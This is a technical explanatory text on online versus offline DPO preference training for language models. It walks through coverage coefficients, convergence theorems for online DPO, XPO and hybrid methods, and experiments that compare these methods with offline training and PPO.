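HyPO and online DPO both sample new responses, but only online DPO gets a preference judgment on each pair. This lets it learn the rewards of responses that the original data missed, but only if the model produces them.

### The training loop

Each round of online DPO has three steps:

1. Draw prompts and sample two responses to each from the current policy.
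2. Ask a person, a reward model or a stronger language model which response is better.
3. Update the policy with the DPO loss on the labeled pairs, then start again with the new policy.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses "online DPO" for the version that collects one pair per round and "iterative DPO" for the one that collects a large batch. Kim and colleagues also call the batched version online.

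Suppose training has reached the drifted policy of the running example, which gives the worthless third response 90% of the time. Of 100 new pairs, about 13 compare the third response with the first. The policy's implicit rewards give the third response a 99.98% chance of winning each comparison, but the first response wins about ten of the 13. Each of those ten adds about 8.7 to the DPO loss, so the next update moves probability away from the third response.

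The source of the new labels determines what online training can learn. Kim and colleagues assume that the labels follow the true preferences, and note that the policy otherwise learns the labeler's preferences. Labels from a reward model fitted to the original offline pairs add no information about what people want.

The DPO loss also has to keep comparing the policy with the original reference policy. If each round used the previous round's policy instead, every round would multiply the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After K rounds, the result would be the optimal policy for β/K instead of β. In the running example at β = 1, the optimal policy gives the first response 73.1% of the time, but ten such rounds would raise that to more than 99.99%.

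### A two-round example

In most of the earlier theorems, coverage is a fixed property of the data. Kim and colleagues study how it changes when the policy being trained also generates the data.

Suppose a prompt has a good response with reward 1 and an ordinary response with reward 0. The reference policy gives the good response 1% of the time. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy gives it 60% of the time. A pair is informative only if it contains both responses, and about 20 of every 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference policy do.

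The table compares offline DPO on 2,000 pairs with two online rounds of 1,000 pairs each. The good response is expected to win 73.1% of the informative comparisons. In every row, it wins about 0.8 standard deviations less often than expected, so that luck affects all rows equally.

| Training data | Informative pairs | Wins for the good response | Estimated reward gap | New probability of the good response | Shortfall in J |
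|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: 1,000 pairs from the reference policy | 20 | 13 | 0.62 | 18% | 0.073 |
| Round 2: 1,000 pairs from the round 1 policy | 298 | 212 | 0.90 | 48% | 0.006 |
| Offline: 2,000 pairs from the reference policy | 40 | 27 | 0.73 | 28% | 0.042 |

The policy after round 1 is still far from optimal. But it gives the good response 18 times as often as the reference policy does, so round 2 has about 15 times as many informative pairs. With the same number of labels, online DPO's final shortfall is one-seventh of offline DPO's.

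Kim and colleagues call this effect the coverage improvement principle. If a batch is large enough, the updated policy lies in a region around the optimal policy where every policy covers the optimal one better than the previous policy did. The next batch is then more informative, and the region shrinks again.

The coverage coefficient here compares how much the features of the responses vary under two policies. It is the smallest number C such that, in every direction of feature space, the variance under the optimal policy is at most C times the variance under the sampling policy. In the example, C is 24 when responses are sampled from the reference policy and 1.6 when they are sampled from the policy after round 1.

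### How fast does online DPO converge?

The main theorem concerns policies of the form π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(θ · φ(y)), where φ(y) is a fixed vector of d features and θ is a vector of weights with norm at most R. θ_opt denotes the weights of the optimal policy, and C(r) denotes the worst coverage coefficient among policies whose weights are within distance r of θ_opt. C(0) is 1, and C(r) is at most e^(2r).

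Suppose the current policy is within distance r_k of θ_opt. After a DPO update on n fresh pairs, the new policy is, with high probability, within a distance r_(k+1) given by

r_(k+1)² = A · C(r_k) / n.

The factor A depends on β, R, the number of features and how much they vary under the optimal policy, and it contains a logarithm of n. If A = 1, C(r) = e^(2r) and the starting distance is 3, then with 1,000 pairs per round the bound falls to 0.64, 0.060 and 0.034 in the first three rounds. It levels off at about 0.033, close to the accuracy that 1,000 pairs from the optimal policy would give. An offline learner with the same bound would need about 113,000 pairs from the reference policy to match the second round's 0.060.

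With only 40 pairs per round, the first step would give a bound of 3.2, which is worse than the starting distance, so the argument could not start. The theorem therefore requires a batch size of at least order C(R), multiplied by factors like those in A. With such a batch, the squared distance after K rounds is at most the larger of R²η^(2K) and a term of order R²/n. Here η is any number between 0 and 1, and a smaller η requires a larger batch. The distance therefore shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor that is set by the batch size and no longer contains the coverage coefficient. The squared distance also bounds KL(π ‖ π_opt), so multiplying it by β bounds the shortfall in J.

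Kim and colleagues prove that any method that learns only from pairs generated by the reference policy needs, in the worst case, at least on the order of C(R)/ε² pairs to get within distance ε of θ_opt. Online DPO needs roughly the larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε). With C(R) = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is a million pairs offline and about 39,000 online, ignoring constants and further logarithms.

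Poor coverage still increases the size of online DPO's first batch, which comes from the reference policy and must be of order C(R). After that, poor coverage does not increase the number of samples needed for each further gain in precision. The comparison assumes that β is about 1/R, which keeps the rewards bounded. Otherwise the batch size contains a factor of e^(4βR). The policy class must include the optimal policy, whose features must vary in every direction.

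The recursion also suggests how to spread labels over the rounds. The number of pairs needed to reduce the distance r by a fixed proportion grows with C(r)/r². If C(r) = e^(2r), this quantity is 881 at distance 5, 7.4 at distance 1 and 122 at distance 0.1. The first and last rounds therefore need the most labels, the first because coverage is poor and the last because high precision takes many comparisons.

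Kim and colleagues also propose a sampler that removes the coverage coefficient. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of prompts and responses, chosen in advance so that their features vary enough in every direction. Two rounds with batches of order dR²/ε² are enough. However, choosing the fixed set requires solving an optimization problem over all possible responses to every prompt, which is unrealistic for a language model. Xiong and colleagues had earlier proposed an algorithm for iterative learning under the same KL penalty. Kim and colleagues report that it needs batches of order d/ε² and at least on the order of d rounds, and that it has to recompute its exploration policy after each round.

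### Online DPO in practice

Kim and colleagues first tested online DPO on TL;DR summarization with a small Pythia model, using a larger Pythia reward model for the labels. They compared five online rounds with five passes of DPO over the pairs from the first round. On average over five runs, the online policy kept improving, while the offline policy leveled off early and then declined.

For general chat, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with a reward model as the labeler. The table gives AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates and scores on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

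| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted (%) | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.0 | 31.4 | 75.9 | 52.5 |
| Offline DPO, three passes | 41.3 | 41.2 | 76.5 | 57.2 |
| Online DPO, round 1 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 76.8 | 53.6 |
| Online DPO, round 2 | 43.2 | 41.0 | 77.4 | 54.9 |
| Online DPO, round 3 | 45.4 | 43.5 | 77.3 | 55.5 |

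After one round, online DPO scores below offline DPO with three passes, but it finishes ahead by about four points on the length-adjusted measure and two on the unadjusted one. Offline DPO scores higher on TruthfulQA. The chat results have no error bars.

In the summarization experiment, the online and offline runs made the same number of passes, but the online run received new labels in every round, so it used about five times as many labels in total. The theorem predicts that online DPO does better with the same number of labels. Testing that prediction would require giving the offline run five times as many pairs from the starting model. Without such a run, the gain could come from better coverage or from more data.

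The same paper tested REBEL, a method that fits differences in reward scores instead of preference labels and uses the previous round's policy as its reference. Its length-adjusted win rate peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A version that subtracts part of the reward the policy has already learned rose to 44.1% in the fifth round. The direction agrees with the theory, but the differences are only about one percentage point.

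### Why online sampling can miss a good response

In the two-round example, the first batch contained the good response about 20 times. If the reference policy gave that response only once in 100,000 draws, a batch of 1,000 pairs would have a 98% chance of missing it. Every pair would then contain two copies of the ordinary response. The DPO loss for such a pair is log 2 for any policy, so the update would leave the policy unchanged, and the next batch would be sampled from it again.

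Xie and colleagues turn this into a lower bound in their Proposition 2.1. Their example has two responses with rewards of 1 and ½, and the reference policy gives the better one with probability e^(−1/(8β)), which is about one in 268,000 at β = 0.01. Online DPO then has about a 37% chance of never sampling the better response in 134,000 rounds. During those rounds, the policy can stay at the reference, whose J is about 0.375 below the optimum. The proposition itself guarantees a gap of at least 1/8. The number of rounds needed to sample the better response grows exponentially with 1/β.

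This agrees with Kim and colleagues' convergence theorem, because a batch that misses the good response is smaller than the theorem requires. Xie and colleagues also distinguish the problem from a lack of online samples, the usual explanation for DPO's disadvantage. Reward-based RLHF with PPO has online samples but fails in the same example.

### Exploration bonuses

Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method that Xie and colleagues propose, gives the policy a reason to try responses that the reference policy rarely produces. It adds one term to the DPO loss:

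DPO loss on all labeled pairs + α × sum of log π(ỹ) over reference responses ỹ.

Here α is a small positive number. Minimizing the added term lowers the probability of typical reference responses and so moves probability to other responses. The term has the opposite sign from the supervised loss of Liu and colleagues, which is a form of pessimism. Training with it is optimistic because it selects, among the rewards that fit the data, those under which the best policy gains a lot over the reference policy. The policy earns a high reward if this optimistic estimate is right, and otherwise the next labels help correct the estimate.

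In the two-response example, the only candidate policies are the reference policy and the optimal one. While the data contain only the common response, both policies have the same DPO loss. XPO's added term favors the optimal policy, which gives the common response less often, so XPO switches to that policy after one round.

XPO also forms each pair differently, taking one response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. After the switch, the current policy almost always gives the better response, so two draws from it would usually be identical and provide no preference information. Drawing one response from each policy allows a direct comparison between the two responses.

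The guarantee for XPO replaces coverage by the reference policy with coverability:

C_cov = the smallest achievable value, over all distributions μ, of the largest ratio π(y|x)/μ(y|x) for any candidate policy and response.

Global coverage fixes μ as the reference policy, whereas coverability requires only that some suitable μ exist. The algorithm does not need to know which one. In the two-response example at β = 0.01, coverability is at most 2, but the global coverage coefficient for unrestricted policies is about 268,000. After T labeled pairs, XPO's shortfall in J is of order

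(V + R) · e^(2R) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T),

where R is now the largest reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies and δ the allowed chance of failure. V limits the implicit rewards, since the theorem assumes that every candidate's log-ratio to the reference policy is at most V/β in size. The bound has no factor of e^(1/β), so β can shrink as data accumulate.

Coverability can still be enormous, since it equals the number of possible responses when the candidate policies include every possible policy. The bound is useful for language only if the policies share enough structure to make coverability much smaller. The added term also makes the training problem non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder to solve as β falls.

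Online DPO-COV is the online version of Chen and colleagues' method for corrupted labels and long responses. It uses the same kind of bonus and the same mixed pairs. It keeps the noise terms and length penalty of offline DPO-COV but reverses the sign of the supervised loss. Its bound contains nearly the same coverability coefficient, except that the covering distribution must be one of the candidate policies. The bound also includes the total size of the label noise under the square root, so the usual rate of 1/√T holds only if this total grows no faster than log T. If a fixed share of labels is wrong by a fixed amount, the total grows in proportion to T and the bound stops shrinking.

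The table leaves out constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the range of rewards. For Kim and colleagues' two methods, ε is a distance between weights; for the other two, it is a shortfall in the objective.

| Method | Responses it labels | Coverage quantity in the bound | Pairs needed for an error of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO (Kim and colleagues) | Two from the current policy | C(R), feature variance near the optimal policy | The larger of R²/ε² and C(R) · log(R/ε) |
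| Two-round sampler (Kim and colleagues) | Half from the current policy, half from a fixed design | None, only the number of features d | dR²/ε² |
| XPO | One from the current policy, one from the reference | Coverability | C_cov · log(number of policies)/ε² |
| Online DPO-COV | One from the current policy, one from the reference | Coverability by a candidate policy | Coverability × (log of the reward class size + total label noise)/ε² |

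Xie and colleagues compared XPO with iterative DPO over three rounds, starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model. XPO ended with a length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate of 29.4%, against 27.3% for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, another automated chat benchmark, XPO scored 27.2 and iterative DPO scored 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that results on both benchmarks can vary by three to four points between random seeds, so these gains could be noise. The experiment also differed from the algorithm they analyzed. Both responses in each pair came from the current policy, which in theory can prevent exploration, and the exploration bonus was zero in the third round.

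### Combining offline pairs with new labels

Developers usually have a set of offline pairs before they pay for new labels. Bose and colleagues add such pairs to XPO. In each round, their method labels one new pair, draws γ pairs from the offline data, and minimizes the XPO loss on these offline pairs together with all the new ones. γ sets how much weight the offline data receive. Bose and colleagues want to avoid assuming coverage of the optimal policy, as they point out Xiong and colleagues did in an earlier analysis of combined data.

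Their general theorem measures how often a policy that fits the earlier pairs can still be badly wrong about new ones. Offline pairs reduce this number because they rule out some of those errors in advance. For rewards linear in d features, they claim that after T new labels the shortfall in J is of order

√(d · d_hyb / T),

where d_hyb is the number of directions that the offline pairs cover poorly. They also give lower bounds of order √(d²/T) for purely online learning and √(d²/n) for purely offline learning from n pairs. If there are 100 features and the offline data cover all but four directions, the claimed rate would cut the shortfall to a fifth of the online lower bound, ignoring constants.

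The printed proof does not establish this rate. It bounds the relevant coefficient by a sum over all d directions, where a direction with variance λ_i in the offline data contributes

2 log(1 + 4T/(γλ_i)).

It then drops the terms for well-covered directions when γ is proportional to T, but those terms are not zero. If the features have length at most 1, λ_i is at most about 4, so each direction contributes at least about 1.4 when γ = T. The sum is therefore still of order d, and the bound is no better than √(d²/T). A larger γ does not help, because the theorem multiplies the sum by 1 + γ/T, which cancels the gain. Taken literally, the claimed rate would also imply no shortfall if the offline data covered every direction, even though a finite number of noisy labels always leaves some error.

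In their survey, Raheja and Pochhi give hybrid methods a rate that interpolates between offline and online learning. Neither the HyPO theorem nor the proof by Bose and colleagues contains such a rate, so it is safer to treat the survey's rate as a conjecture.

Offline pairs may still reduce the number of labels needed. In a simulation with 500 responses and 100 features, Bose and colleagues tested a method that combines offline and online pairs, starting with 500 offline pairs from the reference policy. Offline methods did poorly with those pairs alone. After adding newly labeled pairs, the combined method came closer to the optimum than online methods that used the same total number of pairs. The simulation did not involve a language model, and its rewards were exactly linear in features the learner knew.

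## Do experiments show that coverage explains the gap?

Experiments only partly support coverage as an explanation for the gap. With language models, offline training tends to work better when the data lie close to the starting policy, as the theory suggests. But an offline learner often does worse than an online one even when both train on the same pairs. Fresh samples also help in a test where the reward is known exactly and there are no preference data whose coverage could matter. None of these experiments measured the coefficients in the theorems.

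### Why is coverage hard to measure?

A response's density ratio is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can grow exponentially with length. If a trained policy gives every token 1.1 times its reference probability, the ratio is about 156 for a 53-token summary and 5 × 10^20 for a 500-token answer. Ratios also vary so much between responses that a few extreme ones determine the average.

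Suppose the log-ratios of policy to reference probability are normally distributed over the policy's responses with a mean of 10, which makes the reverse KL 10. The variance must then be 20, because the reference probabilities add up to one. The L₁ coverage coefficient C(π), which is the average density ratio, is e^20, or about 485 million. Half of that average comes from responses that together make up about four in a million of the policy's outputs. A sample of 256 responses would almost never include one of them, and an estimate from that sample would typically be more than ten times too low.

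Reverse KL is much easier to estimate than C(π) because it averages logarithms. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) samples one response to each of 256 prompts. At every token, it computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions, then adds these values along the response. This is less noisy than using only the tokens the policy sampled. The same method doesn't work for C(π), which averages products instead of sums.

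But KL is only a rough stand-in for coverage. In the bell-curve example, the KL implies only that C(π) is at least e^10, about 22,000. Two policies can also have the same KL and very different coverage. A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.64 has a KL of 0.45 and a C(π) of 1.6. A policy that matches the reference, except that 5% of the probability is moved to one very rare response, can have the same KL and a C(π) of about 1,100.

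Coverage is also hard to measure in public preference data when unknown or unavailable models wrote the responses, because nobody can compute how likely those models were to write a given text. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, suggest measuring the average probability of the stored responses under the reference policy. This average measures overlap rather than coverage. In the running example, it is highest when the data contain only the first response, even though such data contain no information about the other two.

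Experimenters therefore usually change the data and observe what happens to the trained policy.

### Giving an offline learner the online learner's data

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used four public datasets: one of summaries, two of conversations labeled for helpfulness or harmlessness, and one of chatbot comparisons. A preference model with 11 billion parameters stood in for human judges and relabeled the training pairs. The offline learner trained on those pairs with the IPO loss. A smaller preference model trained on the same pairs and then labeled the online learner's own samples, on which the online learner trained with the same loss. The two learners and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters each.

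At the same reverse KL, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. Tang and colleagues gave the offline learner one advantage by trying several learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths for it, while keeping one configuration for the online learner. They plot the win rates as curves but don't tabulate them, so the gap is hard to quantify.

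Tang and colleagues then saved all 128,000 pairs that the online learner had generated, 32 in each of 4,000 steps. An offline learner that received them in the original order made the same updates as the online learner, apart from small hardware differences. When they shuffled the pairs, the offline learner did little better than it had on the original data, except on the chatbot dataset, where it came much closer to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, but performance fell as the order became more random.

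The shuffled data contain the same responses and labels, so coverage cannot explain the difference. The order of the pairs also doesn't change the total loss over the dataset, so it doesn't change the minimum. Order matters only because training takes a limited number of steps and stops before reaching that minimum. The coverage theorems apply to a policy that already fits the data to a given accuracy, so they cannot predict this effect.

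The result is compatible with the claim that DPO needs global coverage. The saved pairs cover the policies that the online learner passed through, but an offline learner can drift toward responses that the online learner never sampled, and nothing in the saved data corrects that drift. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the online learner's data is enough for an offline learner, but it does not show that missing coverage is harmless.

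The outcome changed when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary supervised training on the better response in each pair. The offline learner, trained on the shuffled data, then matched the online one over the range of KL that training reached. This fits the theory well, because the supervised loss distinguishes between policies that a contrastive loss can score equally. Once the loss determines the policy, it makes sense that the content of the data would matter more than its order.

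The gap also narrowed as the policy grew from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The best results on shuffled online data approached the online results on two of the three datasets tested, while the gap for the original offline data closed more slowly. Larger models may fit the data more completely, which would make coverage a better explanation for them than for small ones. But Tang and colleagues also reduced the batch size and the number of steps for the larger models, so size was not the only change.

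### Do good responses make good offline data?

Covering a good policy does not seem to be enough for offline training to work well. Tang and colleagues generated both responses in each pair with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labeled the pairs with the 11-billion-parameter judge. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting model.

A small example suggests why. Suppose the starting policy gives an ordinary response 98% of the time and two good responses, A and B, 1% each. The strong policy produces only A and B, so every informative pair compares those two. If the loss is lowest when A is twice as likely as B, then it is equally low for the policies (0.667, 0.333, 0) and (0.014, 0.007, 0.979), where the numbers are the probabilities of A, B and the ordinary response. Gradient descent on separate logits ends at the second policy. That policy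 has learned which good response is better, but it still gives the ordinary response about 98% of the time because no pair compares that response with a good one.

Tang and colleagues give a similar explanation. The usual formula for IPO's best policy assumes that the data source can produce every response, but in practice it produces only a small share of them. They also tried pairs in which one response came from the starting policy and the other from an online policy after 800 steps. These worked better than pairs from the 800-step and final policies, even though the responses within each pair clearly differed in quality in both sets. Neither set consistently beat the original data, whose responses were already close to the starting policy because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned that policy on them.

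These results fit a version of the coverage account in which the data must connect the model's current responses with the better ones it should give.

Tajwar and colleagues changed the position of the best responses as well as the data. They used response length as the true reward, so they could measure it exactly, but trained PPO against a reward model learned from preference pairs. They varied how often PPO drew new samples by generating 64 to 256 responses at a time and using 64 in each gradient step. With larger batches, later steps used samples from an older policy.

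| Test | Best responses | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | As short as possible, which the starting policy rarely writes | Overlap well with the starting policy | Faster progress and better results |
| Mode Length | Near the average length of 203, which the starting policy often writes | Overlap well with the starting policy | Little difference |
| Skew Length | As short as possible | 95% cut to mostly short lengths, 5% from the starting policy | Faster progress and better results, with larger differences in learned reward |

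In the Min Length and Skew Length tests, DPO on freshly sampled pairs learned faster and reached a better result than offline DPO. In the Mode Length test, the two methods performed about equally.

The Skew Length data contain many short responses, so they cover the best policy better than the Min Length data. Yet fresh samples mattered more with the Skew Length data, at least for the learned reward. We would expect the opposite if online sampling helped mainly by making up for poor coverage of the best policy. The experiments did not include the fourth combination, in which the best responses are common under the starting policy but rare in the data. Including it would have helped separate the effect of the data from that of the reward.

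A simpler test from Tajwar and colleagues shows that online sampling has a benefit unrelated to preference data. Responses were sequences of 10 tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and the learner knew the exact reward of every sequence, so there could be no reward errors on uncovered responses. For a fixed number of samples, drawing smaller batches from more recent policies still gave better results. The advantage was larger when the starting policy rarely produced the best responses. Part of the benefit of online training is therefore easier optimization, because as the policy improves, it produces good responses more often and can learn from them.

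The same setting also gives some evidence of drift. With few prompts, offline IPO made preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. With more prompts and the same network, preferred responses could also become less likely, and the lost probability went to responses outside the data. This may have happened because the network had to fit many more comparisons with the same parameters.

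### Safety and code experiments

In a small simulation, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of an uncovered response. They also tested how mismatched data affects a real model. They started with Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. The preference data came from SafeRLHF, which has labels for both helpfulness and safety. The table shows the share of safe answers and a helpfulness score relative to a published model.

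| Training | Safe answers (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca model, no preference training | 41.6 | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4 | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8 | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8 | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8 | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7 | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9 | −2.96 |
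| PPO from the Alpaca model | 99.5 | 1.69 |

Xu and colleagues attribute the rise from 55.4% to 71.8% to a better match between the starting model and the preference data. But fine-tuning on safe responses also teaches safety directly. Another of their tables lists a safety rate of 52.1% for what appears to be the fine-tuned model before DPO, 10.5 points above the Alpaca model. If so, DPO added 13.8 points to the Alpaca model's rate and 19.7 to the fine-tuned model's. Matching the data therefore seems to explain only part of the 16.4-point difference.

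Filtering had a larger effect than matching. Removing pairs cannot add coverage, yet it raised the safety rate from 71.8% to 95.8%, probably because the remaining pairs gave a clearer signal about safety. Removing pairs in which both responses were safe also greatly reduced helpfulness. What the model learns from the labels can therefore matter more than how many responses the data cover.

Iterative DPO generated new responses from the fine-tuned model and labeled them with a learned reward model. Its high safety rate fits the coverage explanation, but each round also replaced the reference policy with the latest model, which lets the policy move further from its starting point. PPO started from the mismatched Alpaca model, yet it reached nearly the same safety rate and was far more helpful. Its reward model may have generalized better, or its KL penalty may have limited drift. The experiment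 doesn't separate these two explanations.

DPO did poorly on programming problems even when it trained on fresh samples. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on CodeContests, a set of competition problems. For each problem, the model could submit 10 programs chosen from 1,000 attempts. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, offline DPO 0%, iterative DPO 3.2% and PPO 22.4%. After offline DPO, the model often wrote meaningless code, which looks like drift toward responses the data did not cover. But iterative DPO trained on the model's own programs, with labels based on nearly perfect automatic tests, and still did worse than supervised training, so poor coverage in the original data cannot be the whole reason it failed.

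The code results are weaker evidence of how well RLHF tolerates poor coverage, because PPO received the test results directly as its reward and had no learned reward that could fail on unfamiliar programs. PPO's scores also depended heavily on tuning. On the introductory problems in APPS, another programming dataset, an initial version of PPO scored 18.0%, compared with 34.2% for iterative DPO. With normalized advantages, a larger batch and a slowly updated reference model, PPO reached 44.4%.

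### Is judging easier than generating?

Swamy and colleagues tested their theorem's prediction that RLHF and DPO perform equally when both can represent the same rewards. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on TL;DR summarization. They started the reward model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, added one linear layer to produce a score, and trained it on the same preference pairs.

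Online training sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and used the best and worst as a new pair. Both offline and online training used the DPO loss with the same settings. The table gives win rates against human-written summaries, with GPT-4o as the judge and three random seeds for each method.

| Training | 1.4B win rate (%) | 2.8B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
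| Offline DPO, one pass | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not given |
| Online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Starting from the supervised model, online DPO beat one pass of offline DPO by about six points at both model sizes, with the same number of gradient steps. Longer training does not explain the gain for the smaller model either. One pass of offline DPO followed by online DPO reached 59.3%, while two passes of offline DPO reached only 52.2%. People provided no new judgments for the online runs, so the gain must have come from better use of the original ones.

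Swamy and colleagues explain this with a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a response is simpler than producing a good one. For example, checking that two numbers multiply to a given product takes one multiplication, but finding the numbers can be very hard. A reward model only has to learn to judge responses, while DPO has to express the same preference through the probability of every token, including those generated before the answer is complete.

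Learning a reward first may require less data because, in the error bounds for learned rewards, the number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there are 2^20 simple rules for judging responses and 2^200 possible policies, learning the rule takes about a tenth as many comparisons as choosing directly among the policies. The reinforcement learning step still searches for a policy, but it needs no more human judgments and returns only policies that are optimal for one of the simple rules.

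This seems to conflict with the equivalence theorem, since Swamy and colleagues use nearly the same network for both tasks. They answer that training may find simple reward functions more easily than complex policies, even within the same function class. Offline DPO would do equally well if it searched only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, but its loss does not identify those policies.

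Tang and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Their smaller preference model classified 70–90% of the training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the preference model read both responses together and the policy scored each one separately. Among the offline policies, accuracy on the stored pairs also had little correlation with win rate.

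The preference model became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the original data. This loss of accuracy is the mechanism behind the coverage theorems, and of these measurements, this one comes closest to testing it directly. A reward model can rank responses more accurately than a policy does and still be inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so the two explanations can both be true.

The experiment by Swamy and colleagues does not show whether online DPO's gain came from better judging, better-matched data, clearer pairs or some combination. The TL;DR comparisons are older than the Pythia models, so other writers or models must have produced the stored summaries. Online DPO replaced them with summaries from the model it was about to train, which improved coverage of the starting policy. It also paired the best and worst of 25 summaries, which made the difference within each pair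 clearer. A sharper test would also train offline DPO on pairs from the starting model with equally clear differences, but labeled without a learned reward model.

The six-point gap shows that online training can have an advantage without the features that Song and colleagues credit in their theorem, because neither run had a bounded reward in its policy loss or a separate reverse-KL penalty on new samples. Swamy and colleagues report further evidence against explanations based only on better regularization or on easier computation with on-policy samples, though they say these factors are hard to rule out completely.

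Hu and colleagues identify another weakness of DPO, unrelated to missing responses. They prove, under mild conditions, that DPO and similar losses cannot improve a policy on prompts where it is poor without worsening it on prompts where it is already ideal. Suppose the ideal policy gives two responses 73.1% and 26.9% of the time, in line with a reward difference of 1, and the reference policy already matches it. With β = 1, DPO changes these probabilities to 88.1% and 11.9%. But exact RLHF with the same rewards and β gives the same result as DPO, so this weakness cannot explain why RLHF would do better.
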